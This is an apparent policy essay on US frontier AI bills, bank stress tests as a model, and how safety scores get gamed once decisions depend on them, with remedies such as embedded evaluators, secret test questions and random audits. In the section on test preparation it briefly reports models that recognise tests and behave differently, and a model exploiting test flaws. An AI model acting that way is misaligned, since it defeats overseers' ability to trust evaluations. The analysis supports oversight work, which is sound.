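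Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies law and AI, agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only if catastrophic harm was imminent. To test Anthropic's commitment, Bullock suggests writing the bill Amodei describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

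A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. During the pause, developers couldn't get permission to continue by showing good test results. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

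Other critics think the proposal is too strict. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes its reception outside Anthropic as chilly. In reactions that Freedom Bunker collected, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that Amodei has thought hard about controlling AI without considering how to control the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and keep newcomers out.

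The worry about unchecked officials is reasonable, but legislators know how to limit such powers with deadlines, hearings and court appeals. The worry that these laws could favor incumbents is harder to answer. Most of these proposals exempt small companies, but a company that grows into a serious rival would then have to meet rules its competitors had helped to write.

Trump objects that strict rules would let China catch up. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A wait that sets work back nine days would use up little of that lead, but a pause of several months could use up most of it. Amodei proposes widening the lead by tightening chip export controls, so his safety rules depend partly on a trade policy that might fail.

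### Federal bills in December 2026

None of the main federal bills on frontier safety had become law by early December. AP found no clear consensus on which ideas final legislation would include. The table shows how the leading proposals would let someone stop a model.

| Proposal | What would stop or slow a model | Who would decide | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Introduced in July, sponsor now rewriting it |
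| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident outside testing | Department of Homeland Security | In a House committee |
| SAFE AI Act | Serious and immediate danger | Federal government | Outline only |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Surpassing human abilities | Congress, in the law itself | Introduced in September |

The FRONTIER Act, from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, is the most detailed bill. The July version would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Under the bill, a risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. This is essentially the earlier comparison between pL and c, but counting the whole public's losses, and the outside body would face the same shortage of numbers.

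An unfavourable assessment wouldn't by itself stop a release. If the outside body found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend its development, internal use or release. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These limits address much of Le Pogam's complaint about unchecked officials.

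The word "imminent" may make the power hard to use. In their most worrying results, developers now tend to say that they cannot rule out a danger, which is far from showing that a catastrophe is close. In the earlier example, a flagged model had a 31% chance of being dangerous, and society would have wanted the developer to hold it back at any chance above 5%. A Secretary who needed convincing evidence could do nothing about that model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis, similarly objects that the bill would let the government see a lot but act only on large events.

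Companies that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and criminal charges if they did so wilfully. The strictest duties apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion over the previous three years, an average of about $4.6 million a day. A company just above that threshold could be fined more than twice its average daily revenue. But a company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so the criminal charges probably matter more for the biggest developers.

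The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. The bill gives test results no role, however alarming they are. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems offered to outsiders. Lieu and his co-author introduced the bill two days after learning of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. That breach began inside a test with an unreleased model, so the bill, read literally, might not cover it.

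The SAFE AI Act, proposed by two Democrats and a Republican, combines safety frameworks and incident reporting with civil penalties and emergency powers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning states could adopt stronger rules.

The main dispute is whether federal law should override state law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants one national standard because he thinks conflicting state rules impose the heaviest costs on small businesses. A Utah legislator on the same panel objected to blocking state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". Trahan has moved towards the legislator's position. Her November revision would keep any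 state law more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not yet agreed to her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The new Congress may be more willing to legislate. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join them. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 67 senators and 290 representatives, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 more representatives. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects it to be hard to win that support without weakening the rules until they are of little use. He sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as incident reporting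 and whistleblower protection, which would produce more information without requiring anyone to act on it.

### Bank stress tests

American banking law uses a formula to set how much capital a large bank must hold, based partly on a regulator's test. Capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors lose anything. A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Every large bank must keep a ratio of at least 4.5%, plus a buffer that depends on its results in a test run by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

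The Fed invents a severe recession and publishes it. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third. The Fed then uses its own models to project each bank's losses and the lowest point its capital ratio would reach. Since 2020 it has used this formula to set the buffer, with a minimum of 2.5%:

Buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

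Suppose a bank's capital ratio would fall from 12% to 9% in the test's recession, and its planned dividends equal 0.6% of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is then 3.6%. Adding the 4.5% minimum brings its required ratio to 8.1%, before the surcharge for the biggest banks. If the ratio would fall to 8% instead, the buffer would automatically be 4.6% and the required ratio 9.1%.

A bank whose ratio falls below 8.1% can stay open, but it has to limit what it pays out in dividends, share buybacks and some bonuses. The limit tightens as the ratio falls further.

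| Capital ratio of the example bank | Share of recent profits it may pay out |
|---|---|
| Above 8.1% | No limit from this rule |
| Above 7.2%, up to 8.1% | 60% |
| Above 6.3%, up to 7.2% | 40% |
| Above 5.4%, up to 6.3% | 20% |
| 5.4% or less | Nothing |

Banks hold far more capital than they did before the 2008 crisis. Stress tests probably contributed, but regulators introduced other capital rules in the same years. The evidence on lending is better. *Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests* (Acharya, Berger and Roman, 2018) found that tested banks lent less, especially to riskier borrowers. *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues, 2020) found that the most affected banks moved away from riskier areas and charged more for small loans. Total lending didn't fall, apparently because smaller banks took over some of the business. Strict AI rules for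 the largest developers could similarly move risky uses to smaller ones.

Publishing the results had its own effect. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, found that tested banks' share prices moved unusually far and their shares traded heavily when the Fed released its results, so investors were learning something from them. The buffer, however, would work just as well if the Fed told each bank its number privately.

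Using a formula hasn't ended arguments about the Fed's judgement. Goldman Sachs asked the Fed to reconsider its 2024 stress test result, and the Fed cut the bank's required capital buffer from 6.4% to 6.2%. In December 2024 banking groups sued, arguing that the Fed should have let the public comment on its models and scenarios. In April 2025 the Fed proposed averaging each bank's results over two years so that the buffers would change less from year to year. In October it proposed publishing its models and future scenarios for comment. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, opposed this because banks could then adjust to the test without becoming safer.

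In February 2026 the Fed decided to keep the existing buffers until 2027 while it considered comments on the models. The 2026 tests went ahead, but their results didn't set new requirements. A regulator can therefore suspend even a well-established formula, although it has to do so openly.

AI regulation lacks three things that make the bank formula possible, one of which is a common scenario. All the large banks are tested against the same hypothetical recession, whereas each AI developer chooses many of its own tests. AISI's simulated network attacks could serve as a common scenario for hacking if every developer's models had to be tested on the same version with the same computing budget. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a wider version of this idea, a government hazard scale for AI modelled on those for nuclear sites and biological laboratories. It also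 proposes placing examiners inside AI companies, like those inside banks.

A second advantage is that the Fed's models can estimate a recession's losses in dollars, using records of how loans performed in past downturns. No regulator has a comparable model for estimating expected harm from a hacking score. Anterola and colleagues had to assume most of the inputs to their estimate of cyber harm, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check such estimates against.

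Penalties are also less finely graded for AI than for banks. A bank with a slightly worse result needs slightly more capital, so the Fed can act on a small difference without causing a crisis. The main American AI proposals give officials emergency powers to suspend or restrict a model, but don't include a schedule linking the severity of the restriction to the test result. A regulator could write a schedule that, for example, limits a model to vetted customers at one hazard level and to the developer's own staff at the next. Officials could then respond to moderately bad results, the kind safety tests most often produce.

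## How scores change once decisions depend on them

Michael Barr worried that banks would adjust to the stress tests without becoming safer. The same concern applies to any score that people use to make decisions. The more a developer can gain or lose from a safety result, the more reason it has to improve the result by any available means, including some that leave the model as dangerous as before.

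### Campbell's and Goodhart's observations

In the 1970s, Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it is meant to monitor. For example, if a government judges schools by an exam, the marks become a worse guide to what pupils know. The teaching may also get worse, as teachers drop whatever the exam leaves out.

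Attempts to control inflation by targeting the money supply led the British economist Charles Goodhart to claim that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes" (quoted in Bevan and Hood, 2006, *What's Measured Is What Matters*). A safety test might similarly predict models' behaviour well for years while no decisions depend on the results, then stop doing so once developers have to pass it before a launch.

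A score can still contain some information when people are rewarded for raising it, and the useful question is how much. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, is therefore too strong. That wording is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

### A developer rewarded for its score

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard economic model of this problem in 1991. In a simple version, a developer can do two kinds of work. Real safety work, a, makes the model safer and raises its score by the same amount. Score-only work, g, raises the score without making the model any safer. The developer receives a reward b for each point, and each kind of work becomes more costly the more of it the developer does:

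Developer's gain = b(a + g) − a²/2 − g²/(2k)

Here k measures how easy the test is to game. One more unit of real work costs a, so the developer keeps going until a = b. One more unit of score-only work costs g/k, so the developer stops at g = kb. The score rises by b + kb, and only b of that comes from real work, a share of 1/(1 + k).

Suppose k is 3 and the reward is 2. The developer does 2 units of real work and 6 units of score-only work, so its score rises by 8 points, but only a quarter of that gain is real. Doubling the reward doubles both kinds of work, so the real share stays at a quarter. The reward still makes the model safer in this version, and a reader who knew k could find the real gain by dividing the score gain by four.

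Nobody knows k, and it probably differs between companies. A developer that refused to game the test would have a k of 0 and gain 2 points, while its rival gained 8 from the same improvement in safety. A regulator comparing the scores would think the rival's model had improved four times as much.

The model also implies how much should depend on a score. If each unit of real safety is worth V to the public, and work that only raises the score is wasted, the net benefit is Vb − (1 + k)b²/2, which is largest when b = V/(1 + k). When k is 3, the reward should be a quarter of what the safety is worth.

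All this assumes that the two kinds of work don't compete for the same engineers. In Holmström and Milgrom's fuller model they can compete, and a larger reward can then draw effort away from anything the test omits. Bevan and Hood summarise the model as showing that when important parts of performance go unmeasured, neither a few good measures nor many poor ones prevent serious distortion. For AI, the unmeasured parts include every dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought to test for.

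Researchers can sometimes estimate how much of a score gain is real by comparing a test that carries rewards with one that doesn't. In the 1990s, Kentucky rewarded schools for gains on a state test. Koretz and Barron (1998), in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, found that gains in mathematics were about four times as large on that test as on a national one. If the national test captured all the real learning, about a quarter of the gain on the state test was real. The two tests covered somewhat different material, so the real share may have been higher.

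### Ambulances and hospitals in England

The English star ratings appeared to work very well. Before the eight-minute ambulance target counted towards the ratings, some services reached only 40% of the most urgent calls in time. By the end of the first year in which it counted, the worst service reached nearly 70% in time.

Bevan and Hood explain some of these figures. Without interference, the number of ambulances arriving in each successive minute should fall fairly smoothly, but in some services it jumped just under the eight-minute limit and dropped sharply afterwards. Health inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under it. The share of emergency calls that services counted as life-threatening also varied, from under 10% to over 50%. There were strong allegations that some services had moved depots from the countryside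 to towns, which would have improved average response times but made rural patients wait longer.

Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the limit. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring them. According to official figures for 2004–05, 96% of patients were dealt with within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had been.

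One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years. This fits Campbell's second prediction, because the care itself got worse, not just the figures.

Some of the improvement was probably real. By March 2003 almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for planned hospital admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Bevan and Hood conclude that the size of the real gain is unknown because nobody systematically audited the data.

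They also describe how Soviet factory directors would beat their production targets by 5% but never by 25%, because planners based the next target on the last result. An AI developer that far exceeded a safety standard might likewise expect a tougher one next year. No developer is known to have acted on this incentive so far. The known changes to AI thresholds, such as Anthropic's revision of its biological threshold, came after models had arguably reached them.

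### Choosing tests and preparing for them

A developer can improve its published results by running several tests and reporting only the best. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each of five similar tests. If the results are independent, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users to vote for the better of two answers, and the ranking affects sales. The site's rules allowed developers to publish only the scores they liked. The ranking doesn't measure safety, and no equivalent count exists for safety tests because developers don't publish a list of every test they ran.

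Some evidence suggests that published safety reports can be more reassuring than the full record. METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with a private version and other internal data, and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic may have left things out to protect trade secrets rather than to look safer, but either way the public version misled readers about the pace of AI development.

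Developers can also train on material close to the test. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems to match a popular public set. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the public ones. The most capable models showed little sign of memorisation.

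Cheating is harder to define for safety tests, because developers ought to train away the faults that tests reveal. After such training, it is difficult to know whether the model has learned a general rule or only the tested cases. GPT-6 Astra did well in OpenAI's test with forbidden targets but badly in AISI's simulated exercise, which left that question open.

A model's behaviour can distort its test scores without anyone at the company intending it. Some models can recognise certain tests and behave differently during them. Others, such as GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's evaluation, exploit flaws in the test.

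### Safety scores that follow general ability

A safety score can also rise because the model has become generally more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general ability and with the amount of computing used in training. A company could therefore present gains in general ability as progress in safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

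In the framework above, work that raises only the score takes no extra effort from the developer, who would have made the model more capable anyway. Suppose a company's last model scored 70 on a safety benchmark and its new one scores 82. If models as capable as the new one usually score 80, the safety team can claim credit for about 2 of the 12 points.

Since that 2024 study, researchers have built tests with this problem in mind. MASK, the benchmark xAI used in its release rule, measures whether a model states its beliefs honestly separately from whether those beliefs are correct. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A model can't pass such a test just by knowing more, though developers can still train models to do well on it.

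Scores linked to ability can still be useful, because users are safer if a more capable model makes fewer dangerous mistakes. But such scores are a poor basis for rewarding safety work, since the money would go to whoever had the largest training run.

### Publishing less

A company that expects investors, courts or regulators to use its results against it may publish fewer of them. Companies do withhold important safety evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could still state their main conclusions about risk, and they listed the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

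It is much less clear that fear of the consequences explains the redactions. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping others speed up. Anthropic sold its shares to the public two weeks later, so it had an obvious reason to avoid bad news, but METR's alarming conclusions still appeared.

If a developer skipped a test to avoid having to publish the result, outsiders would find it almost impossible to tell. Developers have an incentive to do this, but no case has been documented so far.

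### Evaluators who depend on the companies they test

An outside evaluator needs access to a company's models, and the company can give that access to someone else next time. The evaluator therefore has a reason to soften its findings, perhaps only by writing "plausible" where it believes "likely".

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to keep some control over what evaluators publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised editorial independence. But both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to people quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own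 conclusions. It did reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but didn't seek approval over whole reports.

Company staff may also become more careful about what they tell evaluators. OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Formosa Deportiva's repost of a CNBC article. Even if OpenAI is right, the firings give its remaining staff a reason to tell evaluators less.

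There is no documented case of an AI evaluator softening a finding to keep its access, and some evidence suggests the opposite. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. Evaluators with less secure funding may be less independent, and readers would find it hard to recognise a softened finding.

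Factory inspections in India provide much better evidence of both the problem and a remedy. In Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher, much like the ambulance times. In an experiment, the researchers assigned some auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

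The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Still, AI evaluation currently has none of these protections as a rule. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. A common fund that paid evaluators and assigned them to companies would be closer to the arrangement in Gujarat.

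### Evaluators inside the companies

The table shows how much of the promised employee-like access the embedded evaluators had received by late November, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Task | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
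| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope, needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert their safeguards | Six people for four months, selected models and training data |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Records and partly trained versions from that run only |
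| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's position at Anthropic comes fairly close to the promise. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can require only narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. thezvi notes that none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI responds that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen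 these relationships.

OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. These rules remove much of the advantage of working on site. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in America and Australia, where inspectors get a useful tip-off from staff on almost every visit. An employee who wants to report a broken promise is unlikely to do so if OpenAI has to be involved.

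Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential. These disclosures should at least stop readers from mistaking a restricted investigation for a complete one.

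Reasonable evidence suggests that on-site inspectors find things that reported figures conceal. Health inspectors uncovered much of the gaming in England during visits. METR used about 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews to find that Anthropic's report understated the acceleration. That arrangement began before the embedded programme.

Outside investigators need time as well as access. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three admits in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details.

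### Secret questions, several measures and random audits

Other remedies try to make score-only work more difficult, which lowers k in the model. If it became three times as difficult, k would fall from 3 to 1, and half of any gain in the score would reflect a real improvement in safety. The best reward would double, from a quarter of the value of safety to half.

The new arithmetic problems show that unseen questions can expose a model that has memorised old ones. The benchmark organisation MLCommons keeps reserve sets of safety-test prompts so that it can rotate them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Keeping prompts secret is difficult because a developer that hosts its own model can normally see every question a tester asks. Researchers at Google DeepMind describe an arrangement in which Google cannot see the questions, and think it will matter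 most for tests of hacking and tests by governments.

When test questions are secret, outsiders can't check whether they are any good. Bevan and Hood suggest publishing the procedure beforehand and the details afterwards, much as drivers may know where the speed cameras are without knowing which ones are switched on.

Adding more measures helps only if the same trick doesn't improve all of them. The English ratings combined about 50 targets, and hospitals gamed them anyway. One study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care. The survey of emergency patients was more useful than another target would have been, because hospitals didn't control the answers. Incident reports from customers could provide a similar check on AI systems.

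A better measure can also replace a bad one. English officials eventually changed the ambulance target so that the right vehicle had to arrive within seven minutes, according to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*. Getting just any vehicle to the patient in time no longer met the target.

Random audits can remove the incentive to game a test. Suppose a developer earns a reward of b for each point it falsely gains, and an auditor checks one result in five, always detects gaming, cancels the false gain and imposes a fine. The developer keeps the reward four times out of five, so a fine of 4b per point reduces its expected profit to zero. If the auditor detects gaming in only half of the gamed results it checks, the fine has to be 9b per point.

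In England, spot checks at 41 hospital trusts found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Audits can therefore find false figures, and evidence from Brazil suggests that they can also deter some misconduct. The federal government there audited the spending of municipalities chosen by lottery. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) estimated that an audit reduced later corruption by 8%.

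An AI auditor could pick a published result at random, rerun the test on the same version of the model, and check the company's records for tests it had left out. This would catch invented scores and selective reporting. The auditor would also need some new questions, because a model trained on material close to the test would get the same inflated score again.
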